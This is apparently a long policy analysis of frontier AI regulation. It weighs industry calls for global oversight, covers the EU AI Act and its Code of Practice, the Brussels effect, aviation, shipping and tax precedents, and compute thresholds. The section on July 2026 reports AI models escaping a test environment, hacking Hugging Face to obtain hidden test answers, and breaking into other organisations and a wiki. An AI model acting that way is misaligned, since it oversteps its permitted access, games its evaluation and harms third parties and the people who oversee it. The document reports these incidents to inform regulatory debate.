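Another reply is that a company that says competition prevents it from slowing down alone may still sincerely want a limit on everyone. This is a better explanation of why OpenAI doesn't simply pause than of why it resisted the AI Act, which applies to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alike when they sell in Europe. The Act puts them at a disadvantage only against developers who stay out of Europe or ignore its law.

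### Moving the dispute to a friendlier forum

A company can also gain from a change of forum even when the new rules are not distant. It does better where the people writing the rules know it, depend on it or come from its own country, so it argues that the subject belongs there. If the argument succeeds, legislators elsewhere either do not legislate or pass a general law and leave the details to the friendlier forum.

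OpenAI's 2026 proposals for a global body put its home country, the United States, in the lead. In the version SiliconANGLE describes, the forum would also make AI available to countries and companies that follow its rules. To do this, the forum would have to work closely with the developers who supply the AI, which would give them a strong position from the start.

Critics see the same thing happening within Europe, where the AI Act leaves many details to technical standards and the Code of Practice. An anonymous participant in standard-setting told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies keep whole teams for this work and also send consultants, who need not disclose their clients. For the Code, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, developers had their own workshops with the people chairing the drafting, which about 350 other organisations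 could not access. At the general meetings, these organisations submitted questions in advance and voted on which the AI Office should consider, and they could not unmute themselves. Developers could also threaten not to sign, and the Code would have been nearly pointless without them. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, likewise objected to the privileged access of a few American companies. Google made the opposite complaint to the European Commission, that other participants heavily outweighed developers.

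Industry puts considerable effort into lobbying in Brussels. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations and 12 with civil society. The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026) reports a similar share across a wider range of subjects in 2025, when 84% of 13 commissioners' meetings were with business. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* puts the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels at more than €150 million a year.

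These numbers support the forum-shifting charge less than they seem to. If companies already have most of the meetings in Brussels, it is not obvious why they would want to leave. Industry is also well represented in Washington, where it had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in 2023, according to research that Wei and colleagues cite. The results in each place are better evidence. The EU passed a binding law with large fines. Altman told Axios in 2026 that Congress had not produced the "basic framework" he had expected after his 2023 testimony (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*). A forum that produces no rules is ideal for a company that wants none, however many meetings the company gets elsewhere.

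But a company's interest in an international forum doesn't make it the wrong forum, or weaken the argument for overseeing AI at that level. The charge of opportunism is a warning about the new body's design, and a good reason to ask who would choose its experts and who would pay them.

### Burdening smaller rivals

Critics on the American right often worry more about companies wanting regulation than about companies escaping it. In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the columnist Erick Erickson recalls that the US Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new trunk airline in 40 years. Bourgeot thought that Altman's licences would similarly make it harder for newcomers to enter the market.

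Regulation can benefit large companies when the cost of complying is fixed. Suppose a safety duty costs every company it covers €5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in €10 billion a year and 10% for one that takes in €50 million. If the smaller company closes or never starts, the larger one may gain more in sales than it spends on compliance.

The company doesn't have to invent the case for the rule, because other people already believe in it. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, applies the "bootlegger and Baptist" theory to AI regulation. The name comes from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers supported because the laws helped their illegal sales. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The theory explains how a self-serving rule can win support, but it doesn't show that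 the rule is bad, because the Baptists may be right.

The main reply is that rules limited to frontier models exempt small developers, as OpenAI's May 2023 proposal explicitly did. One economist interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs a billion dollars, because that cost is already a far larger barrier. Only three of the interviews mentioned using regulation against competitors.

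That answers the charge for startups, but not for companies just behind the leaders, which can afford to build a frontier model but have smaller safety departments. A former congressional staffer gave Wei and colleagues a more plausible version of the charge, which is that a large company may want the law to require what it already does. Its own costs then hardly change, while its competitors have to catch up.

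### Supplying the expertise

Regulators writing rules for frontier models need to know what the models can do. Developers know the most about this because they have the models, the computers to test them and many of the specialists. When officials ask for help, developers supply their own tests, definitions of risk and views of what is feasible, so the rules tend to require what developers already measure. This can happen without anyone lying, because answers to some questions are better funded than answers to others.

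In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) describe how safety evaluations can help delay regulation. Companies present evaluation as a rigorous but young science, then argue that legislators should wait for it to mature. Amodei made that argument about a California bill in 2024. In the meantime, the companies' voluntary standards take the place of law. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares calls for more evidence before regulation with the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. Yew and Judge say that safety techniques may work well and still help delay regulation.

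Companies also propose whole governance frameworks. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) appeared in June, the same week Altman met congressional leaders. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that Washington was then searching for a federal approach. Officials without a draft of their own are likely to start from a company's. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, agrees that AI needs regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

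The best recent data on the public part of this process don't support the charge. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments that companies, universities, campaign groups and others had sent to US federal agencies about 40 possible AI rules and requests for information. It used a language model to extract the sources cited in each comment. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society supplied more research and legal sources. However, counting citations misses unpublished test results and private briefings, where developers have the greatest advantage.

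Keeping companies out of rulemaking would be a poor remedy, since rules written by people who don't understand the technology can be useless or harmful. Wei and colleagues call industry participation inevitable and often desirable, and recommend more technical staff in government and independent funding for research. The AI Office's inspection powers serve the same purpose by letting officials check what a developer tells them.

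### Two charges that don't add up

Critics often accuse the same company of using regulation to shut out rivals and of trying to escape regulation. Both motives are selfish, but they would lead to different behaviour.

| Choice | A company that wants to raise rivals' costs | A company that wants to avoid rules |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness | Asks for demanding duties with high fixed costs | Asks for voluntary commitments |
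| Coverage | Asks for a low threshold that catches smaller rivals | Asks for a threshold or exemption that leaves it out |
| Timing | Wants the law soon | Wants delay |
| Enforcement | Wants real inspections and fines | Wants little or none |

A company that wanted to burden small rivals would welcome a broad European law with heavy paperwork. OpenAI's resistance to the "high risk" label and its proposal to exempt small rivals are therefore evidence against the charge that it had this aim. Both fit much better with the charge that it wanted to avoid regulation, which is also the one that worried most of Wei and colleagues' experts. A global regime that never arrives cannot burden anybody, so someone who calls the 2023 proposal for an "IAEA for AI" an empty gesture can't also call it an effective plan to lock out competitors.

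Critics can still combine the charges if they are more specific. They could argue that a company wants a law that copies its own practices and opposes every law that goes further, or that it wants licences at home and no rules in Europe. They could also argue that different companies want different things, as in October 2023, when Microsoft asked for the AI Act to cover only the most capable foundation models and Google asked negotiators to reject a special tier for them. Each of these claims can be tested. If critics instead treat support for any rule as proof of empire-building and opposition as proof of evasion, nothing a company did could count in its favour.

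### Signs of sincere support

A public call for global oversight is weak evidence of sincerity because a strategic company would make it too. Suppose 95% of sincere companies and 90% of strategic ones would do so. An observer who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a company was sincere should raise that to only 51% after hearing the call. Now suppose 80% of sincere companies and 20% of strategic ones would take some step that required a larger sacrifice. Seeing a company take it should raise the chance from 50% to 80%. These percentages are invented, but they show why an action is better evidence of sincerity when a strategic company would have to give up a lot to copy it.

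One such step is for the company to accept, in the meantime, a regional version of the duty it wants worldwide. This uses Leufer's "floor" as a test. The test is fair for duties such as evaluation and incident reporting, but not for a cap on the growth of capabilities, which achieves little if only one region imposes it. OpenAI promised in 2026 to develop standards with other frontier laboratories "with or without government support". That promise has some value, but a company can leave a voluntary scheme when it becomes inconvenient.

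Another sign is proposing workable text that names who must comply, what they must do, who checks, and what happens if they fail. A Commission official complained that at a meeting in June 2022 OpenAI had not said "what good regulation should look like". By 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were offering American legislators detailed proposals. Detailed proposals can still be weak. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, dismisses Anthropic's draft bill as a bad joke. According to the Politico report he quotes, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. But he could make that criticism only because the draft set a specific threshold, which a general call for sensible rules would not do.

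Supporting a bill while the vote is still open can also change the result and annoys allies who oppose it, whereas supporting one that is sure to pass carries no risk and may win some gratitude. The outcome was still open for California's SB 1047 in 2024. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* says that the bill covered only a very narrow class of advanced models from the largest companies, and that much of the industry still fought it hard.

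Accepting enforcement is the most demanding sign of sincerity, because endorsing a duty that nobody checks commits a company to little. During the negotiations on the AI Act, Microsoft welcomed the European Parliament's "more targeted approach" to foundation models but wanted to remove references to independent experts, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. A sincere company may distrust a particular inspector, for example because it fears that its model weights will leak, but it can say which inspector it would accept and on what conditions it would allow an inspection.

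## The case that regional rules lead to global ones

Some supporters of international oversight want the EU to enforce its rules on frontier models now while governments negotiate a global regime, because they expect EU enforcement to help bring that regime about. If they are right, a useful regional rule never meets the condition given earlier for opposing one, since it does some good by itself and makes a global regime more likely.

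### What a regional law does in the meantime

The simplest reason to support both levels is that a regional law protects people while governments are still negotiating. Few countries have one. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, compared the rules of 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, including the EU. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to evaluate their models. (The sample leaves out the United States and China.)

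Enforcing a regional law also trains inspectors. An international inspectorate would need people who know how to test a frontier model, what access to ask for and how to keep the weights secure. Schwab and colleagues found that almost all the evaluation bodies in their sample lacked the power to act on their findings, so their staff learn to study models but not to regulate a company that disagrees with them. The nuclear field, which OpenAI chose for its comparison, offers a precedent. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear community, were checking civil nuclear material for years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and the IAEA later agreed to work alongside them.

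The third benefit is that global negotiators get a text someone has already tried out. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) calls the Code of Practice a playbook for other governments, and suggests that the AI Office publish an account of what worked and what went wrong in the drafting. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise thought the Code's safety chapter might indicate what the world will come to expect of frontier developers. Negotiators who start from such a text can argue about particular clauses, with some evidence of how each one works.

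### An early test in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were trying to get the hidden answers to their test. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* quotes Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the AI Act for the European Parliament, complaining that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The AI Office's enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August.

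The "we" in Benifei's complaint fits the Parliament and the public better than it fits the regulator. Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI had informed them before it told the public, and that Anthropic had done the same about Claude models that hacked three organisations during tests (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

Reporting of other incidents was uneven. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirms that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. OpenAI did file a report about agents that had taken over a German wiki, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that outside researchers discovered that incident, not OpenAI or the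 AI Office.

The incidents also exposed a gap in the law. The duties on systemic-risk models begin when a company places a model on the market, but OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one that it never released. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones. The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January, and notes that lawyers question how far the Act applies to research.

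People who support both regional and global rules can use even this gap to support their case. Treaty drafters now know that incident reporting should begin when a developer starts testing a model, because a duty that begins at release can miss some of the most alarming events. A sceptic can reply that in the first big test of the EU's rules, the regulator depended on what companies chose to tell it. Both points are right, and the second is a reason to give a future inspectorate better sources of information than the AI Office had in July.

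### How EU rules spread

The Brussels effect, a term from a 2012 paper by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, is the usual explanation for how European rules become global. Companies may apply an EU rule everywhere because that is cheaper than running two systems, or other governments may copy the rule into their own law. The GDPR, the EU's 2016 data protection law, spread in both ways.

Besides the political will to make strict rules, Bradford's theory requires four conditions, and frontier models meet some of them much better than others.

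The EU has about 450 million consumers. Mok, in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, thinks that market size matters as much for AI as for earlier technologies, and that foreign developers can enter the European market more easily than the Chinese one. The EU clearly meets the market-size condition, though a developer that already sells in the United States can do without European customers more easily than a small exporter can.

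A large market has little influence if nobody can check compliance. In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission had asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. If the safety team concentrated on six leading developers, each would get about six people. That could be enough people to read reports carefully and commission outside tests, but very few to inspect several new models a year. Five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks.

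Strict rules on capital tend to fail because investors can move money elsewhere, but a company cannot move its customers out of Europe. The AI Act applies wherever a provider is based, so training a model abroad does not avoid it either. The condition therefore holds for models on sale in Europe, but not for models that a laboratory uses only internally, as the Hugging Face case showed. A developer can also leave the market or delay a release.

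A company will apply an EU rule everywhere if a separate version for the rest of the world would cost more than it saves. If a safeguard costs €10 million a year to run outside Europe, and maintaining a second model without it would cost €30 million, the company will keep the safeguard everywhere. If the rule instead requires a report that would cost €2 million to adapt for other countries, the company will write it only for Brussels, because not adapting it costs nothing.

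Experts disagree about which example is closer to reality. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard, that most AI compliance consists of documents, which companies can easily vary by region while keeping the trained model the same everywhere. He makes an exception for frontier models, where the EU may eventually require changes to the model itself. Schwab and colleagues also cite an opposing argument that the Code's safety measures already apply to the model, so companies that sign the Code will in practice follow it worldwide.

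The second view seems more accurate for safety testing, since a developer that found a danger while preparing its European report would have trouble explaining to an American court why it had protected only Europeans. But the first view is more accurate for paperwork, and for inspection, since a regulator in Canada has no right to see what the AI Office sees.

In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) also proposes that the AI Office set a standard format for evaluation summaries. Each summary would list the model version tested, the access evaluators had, the methods they used to draw out the model's abilities, the statistical tests they ran and the hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo could then use the summary to decide whether the evaluation was good enough, without ordering another one. Christoph warns that without a common format, the EU's investment may become "an expensive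 island".

So far there is more evidence of compliance in Europe than of influence beyond it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the Code, and Chatham House took this as a sign that companies complain about EU rules but mostly follow them. But signing does not commit a company to follow the Code in India. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies' privacy documents still use the GDPR's vocabulary, while only Mistral's mention the AI Act. This is weak evidence against a Brussels effect, because privacy policies would not be expected to cover matters such as tests for biological weapons.

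Governments have copied the Act even less. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, found that Peru had followed the European model and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. South Korea passed a law that uses the EU's language of risk and transparency, but it requires no heavy checks before launch and caps fines at about €21,000. CEPA points to the Act's complexity, its high initial costs and the EU's decision to legislate before international talks had produced much. Mok adds that many countries now want AI models of their own, which makes them less willing to adopt someone else's rules.

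The Brussels effect is therefore more likely to reach frontier models through developers' practices than through laws passed in other countries. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, contrasts it with a less ambitious idea, that the AI Act is one approach among several and governments learn from each other's results. Such learning would still help negotiators, even if no other country adopted the whole Act.

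### How a regional rule can backfire

The more influence a regional rule has, the more damage its mistakes can do. A government that copies the AI Act may also copy duties that it cannot enforce or that suit a different economy. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports that critics worry about this in developing countries, whose social norms and enforcement capacity differ from Europe's. Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* treats the quality of the regulation as a precondition for its influence as a model. The EU has already amended the Act once, but a country that copied the original would have to amend its own law. Companies that have paid to comply with a poor standard may also defend it, since changing it would cost them money and might help their rivals.

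Retaliation is a more immediate danger. Soares reports that after the Commission announced it would fine Google €890 million under a separate competition law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke the same response. If the EU then backed down, other governments would learn that even a market of its size could not enforce such rules, and they would learn much the same thing if it never fined anyone. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* expects the first months of enforcement to affect whether regulators elsewhere take the European model seriously.

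Companies can also keep products out of Europe. In 2024, Meta withheld a version of its Llama model that could process images, and blamed the unpredictable European regulatory environment. If a company withholds a very capable model, both customers and regulators may lose access to it. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. At a hearing that May, the AI Office's director reminded legislators that Anthropic would come under her office's enforcement powers in August if it wanted to operate in the EU (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). But those powers are much less useful when a company can wait to sell its model in Europe.

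Anton Leicht, a policy researcher whose views Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that the United States treats control over its AI industry as a strategic matter and will not let other countries' laws constrain it. In his view, the Brussels effect worked because few people in Washington paid attention to European technology rules. He thinks countries without frontier developers should focus on how people use AI within their borders. Like the worry about foreign competitors, his argument is a stronger objection to regional limits on development than to testing and incident reporting.

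In earlier disputes over aviation, shipping and taxation, industries or governments asked for a global solution instead of a regional or national one, and enough time has passed to see the results.

### Foreign flights in the EU carbon market

The EU's emissions trading system caps the total emissions of the industries it covers and makes companies hand in a tradable allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. A 2008 law extended the system to aviation from January 2012. It covered foreign airlines and the full length of every flight to or from Europe, so an American airline flying from San Francisco to Frankfurt needed allowances even for its emissions over the United States.

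Airlines said they wanted ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, to create a single worldwide scheme. American carriers sued, and the EU's highest court ruled against them in December 2011. China barred its airlines from taking part, and Congress passed a law that allowed the US government to do the same. Airbus and several European airlines, afraid of a trade war, also pressed their governments to retreat. The Commission answered that the Kyoto Protocol had given ICAO responsibility for these emissions in 1997 and that the agency still had no scheme.

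In November 2012, ICAO's council set up a high-level group to work on a global scheme. Three days later, the European Commission proposed suspending its rule for flights between Europe and other continents. ICAO's member states agreed in 2013 to design the global scheme and adopted it in 2016 under the name CORSIA. They had achieved more in four years than in the previous fifteen, so the European law very probably sped up the talks. The suspension probably helped too, because it let other governments negotiate without seeming to give in.

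The global scheme, CORSIA, is far weaker. Airlines buy credits from projects that cut emissions elsewhere, but only for the part of the industry's international emissions that exceeds 85% of the 2019 level, and their own emissions are not capped. For 2024 that part came to about 15% of an airline's covered emissions. At assumed prices of roughly €70 for an EU allowance and €20 for a CORSIA credit, an airline that emits a million tonnes would pay €70 million under the EU scheme if all its flights were within Europe and it had to buy every allowance, compared with €3 million under CORSIA.

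The EU kept applying its trading system to flights within Europe, and in 2026 it stopped giving airlines free allowances for them. CORSIA becomes mandatory for most large aviation countries in 2027, including China and India, which had not joined voluntarily. A 2023 EU law instructed the Commission to assess CORSIA by July 2026 and, if it was too weak, to propose extending the European system to flights that leave Europe. IATA, the airlines' trade body, wants CORSIA to replace the European system even on flights within Europe. Its members asked for a global rule because they disliked the regional one, and they now cite CORSIA, the weaker of the two, as a reason to abolish what is left of the European system.

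### Ships

The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, has argued for years that a global industry needs global rules from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. It warned that European carbon charges would distort trade and disrupt the IMO's negotiations. The EU repeatedly legislated anyway, and the results varied by subject.

| Subject | EU rule | IMO rule | Which is stricter |
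|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur in fuel | 2012 law: at most 0.5% in EU waters from 2020 | 2016 decision: at most 0.5% worldwide from 2020 | The same limit; the IMO's covers far more sea |
| Reporting of fuel use and emissions | 2015 law: data from 2018, published ship by ship | 2016 decision: data from 2019, published without ships' names | The EU's |
| Paying for carbon | Trading system from 2024 | Draft agreed in April 2025, not adopted that year | The EU's, since the IMO has no charge in force |

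The limit on sulphur in ship fuel is the best case for supporting both regional and global rules. In 2008, the IMO set the limit to start in 2020 but kept the option of delaying it until 2025. The EU then set 2020 as the start date in its own law, whatever the IMO decided. A delay would have left shipowners with one limit in Europe and another elsewhere. In 2016, the IMO kept the 2020 date, though supplies of cleaner fuel also influenced its decision.

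The EU was more careful with carbon from ships than it had been with aviation. Its system covers all emissions on voyages between EU ports but only half of those on voyages to or from other countries. The law also requires the Commission to review the system if the IMO adopts a global charge, so that shipowners do not pay twice. A similar clause in a regional AI law would address a company's fear of having to satisfy two inspectorates indefinitely.

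The IMO's draft would have set a worldwide standard for emissions from ships' fuel and charged ships that missed it. The International Chamber of Shipping supported it, which is some evidence of the industry's sincerity, although several large shipowners did not. The US government threatened countries that voted for the draft with port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions. In October 2025, IMO members voted 57 to 49 to put off the decision for a year. Ships in Europe would have paid nothing if the EU had waited for the IMO. Instead, the European charge continued to rise on schedule, and from 2026 shipowners must pay for all the emissions it covers rather than a fraction.

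### Digital services taxes

Large technology companies can earn a lot of money in a country where they have few staff and pay little tax. After several member states blocked an EU-wide tax on digital revenue, France introduced its own in 2019, at 3% of revenue from services such as online advertising. Britain, Italy, Spain and others followed. The French government promised to withdraw its tax once the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries running global talks on the subject, had agreed on a replacement.

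The Trump and Biden administrations both called the taxes discriminatory and prepared tariffs in response, Trump's on French goods and Biden's on goods from Britain, Italy, Spain and three other countries. Technology companies mostly asked for a global solution. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2020 that Facebook welcomed the OECD's work and accepted that it might have to pay more tax as a result. In October 2021, more than 130 countries agreed to share out the right to tax the largest companies' profits and to abolish digital services taxes. The national taxes helped to produce this deal, because getting rid of them was the main thing the United States stood to gain.

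The deal was broader than the national taxes but often milder. It would have let countries where a company has customers tax a quarter of its profit above a 10% margin. A company with €100 billion in revenue and €30 billion in profit would have €20 billion above that margin, so €5 billion would be shared among those countries. If 5% of its sales were in France, France could tax €250 million, which would raise about €63 million at a corporate tax rate of 25%. A 3% tax on the company's €5 billion of French revenue would raise €150 million if all of that revenue came from taxable services. A company with a margin of 10% or less would owe nothing under the global rule.

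France could collect only the second of these sums, because the treaty never took effect. It needed American ratification, and governments missed the June 2024 deadline for signing it. In January 2025, Trump declared that the OECD deal had no force in the United States. Canada dropped its own digital tax that June after he broke off trade talks over it. France, Britain, Italy and Spain were still collecting theirs at the start of 2026. A second part of the 2021 deal, a minimum tax of 15% on large companies' profits, became law in many countries, but in January 2026 those countries agreed to exempt American corporate groups from its main provisions.

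### Where AI differs

All three precedents suggest that regional or national rules can speed up global talks, and the sulphur case shows that the global rule need not be weaker. They also suggest that regulators should not give up a working rule in exchange for a promise. But nobody can know what ICAO or the OECD would have done without the pressure, and the three cases are not representative of regulation in general, since each involved a dispute over the level at which to regulate.

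AI is in some ways an easier case for the EU than carbon charges and digital taxes. Those moved money from foreign companies to European treasuries, which partly explains the anger they caused. Testing and incident reporting requirements raise no revenue unless a company breaks them. A developer also benefits from finding a dangerous flaw before its customers or thieves do, while an airline gets little from cutting its own emissions.

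Other differences make a global agreement on AI harder to reach. Ships and aircraft have to come to Europe to serve it, but a developer can sell Europeans an older model and keep its best one for customers at home. Regulators can count tonnes of carbon or euros of revenue, while specialists still disagree about how to measure the danger a model poses. ICAO, the IMO and the OECD already existed when the EU or its members acted, so governments had a place to negotiate global rules. AI has no comparable body with an agreed mandate, and most frontier developers are in two countries, either of which could make a global agreement nearly useless by staying out.

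Timing matters too, because developers now replace their best models within months. Nineteen years passed between the Kyoto Protocol and CORSIA. Even if regional AI rules lead to global ones as quickly as they did in aviation, several generations of frontier models will be released and replaced while only the regional rules apply.

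## Whether the AI Act already targets frontier models

The argument from scope depends on the AI Act being broad and international proposals being narrow, but only some parts of the Act fit that description.

The bans, high-risk rules and transparency duties make up much of the law and are deliberately broad. A hiring tool built on a small, cheap model can be high-risk, while a frontier model used to draft poems is not.

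Complaints about overregulation often concern this part of the Act. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) objects to "excessive demand on high-risk AI systems" and calls the 2026 amendments more cosmetic than real. A company that thinks only frontier models need special oversight can make the same objection.

The other two layers apply to models, and whether a model falls under them depends mainly on how much arithmetic went into training it.

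### Estimating training compute

A language model learns by processing text in small pieces called tokens and adjusting its weights, also called parameters. For each token, each parameter takes about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training software works out how to improve it. The total training compute C is therefore roughly:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

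Training a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same number of tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. The smaller model would also cross the threshold if its developer trained it on 24 trillion tokens.

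Developers can instead multiply the number of chips by the training time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed the chips achieve. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days.

The Commission accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30%, so two honest providers could put the same borderline model on different sides of the threshold. Providers must count the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic training data. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Safety tests and failed experiments do not count, so more thorough testing doesn't move a model closer to the threshold.

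### The lower threshold

The threshold for counting as a general-purpose model is 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. It was 10^22 in the version the Commission consulted on in April 2025, according to *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation*. The Commission raised it after concluding that its examples of models below 10^23 FLOP were academic and non-profit research models, not typical of what the Act should cover.

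Even the higher threshold is far below the frontier. One of the European Commission's examples is a language model with 600 million parameters, small enough to run on a phone. Its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and put it over the threshold. Another model has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold because its developer trained it on much less text. The threshold is only a guide, and a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much compute its training used.

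This layer is broader than anything OpenAI proposed for an international body, but its duties are light. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes two further limits. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model poses systemic risk. A business that fine-tunes someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which very few do.

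### How a model comes to pose "systemic risk"

A model legally counts as posing systemic risk if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to meet this test.

A provider has to estimate the training compute before the main training run begins. If it expects to cross the threshold, it must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It may argue in the notification that its model is an exception, but it must supply evidence, such as benchmark scores or forecasts based on smaller models. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason for an exception. A model that could help someone build a weapon but refuses to do so still has the capability, and the provider still has to maintain the safeguard. The duties continue while the Commission considers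 the argument and end if it accepts, although the provider must notify it again if the facts change.

Since the test compares a model with the most advanced ones, it becomes harder to meet as the frontier advances. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have been near the frontier in 2023 and could be far behind it in 2026. This should keep the category narrow even if nobody updates the threshold, but every provider of an outdated model has to apply for an exception, and the Commission wants arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

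The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. This power allows the EU to respond to a small model with unexpected abilities, but only after someone notices them.

Officials can change the threshold by a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note that made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one.

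### What the Code asks of frontier developers

The AI Act states the duties of providers of systemic-risk models in a few broad phrases, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* turns them into procedures. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is relevant only to what the European Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models".

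A company that signs the Code starts by writing a framework for managing systemic risks. For each major risk, it defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and describes the safeguards that each tier would require. It also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The framework must be ready at least two weeks before the model's release.

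The company then evaluates the model, partly through open-ended tests for unexpected abilities, and estimates how likely and how severe each kind of harm would be. It compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk, leaving a safety margin. If the risk is too high, the company must not continue developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced it.

Before releasing a model, the company sends the AI Office a report justifying the release. The report includes all relevant evaluation results and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that officials can judge the tests for themselves. It also outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

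The company must protect the model's weights against thieves and insiders, unless anyone can already download a more capable model. It must also give independent evaluators free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that the company must assign four responsibilities internally: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

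*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to someone's health, property or fundamental rights.

The Code's main weakness is that each company writes the criteria for judging its own models, although it must justify them to the AI Office.

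### Comparison with OpenAI's proposals

In its June 2026 blueprint for a US federal framework, OpenAI proposed many of the same measures as the Code. Companies would have to evaluate severe risks, report incidents and secure unreleased weights, and would face penalties if they failed to comply. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would evaluate the most capable models before release. The table compares the blueprint with the Code and with OpenAI's 2023 post.

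| Subject | Code of Practice | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates the model | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | An international authority could inspect it | The developer, and later CAISI as well |
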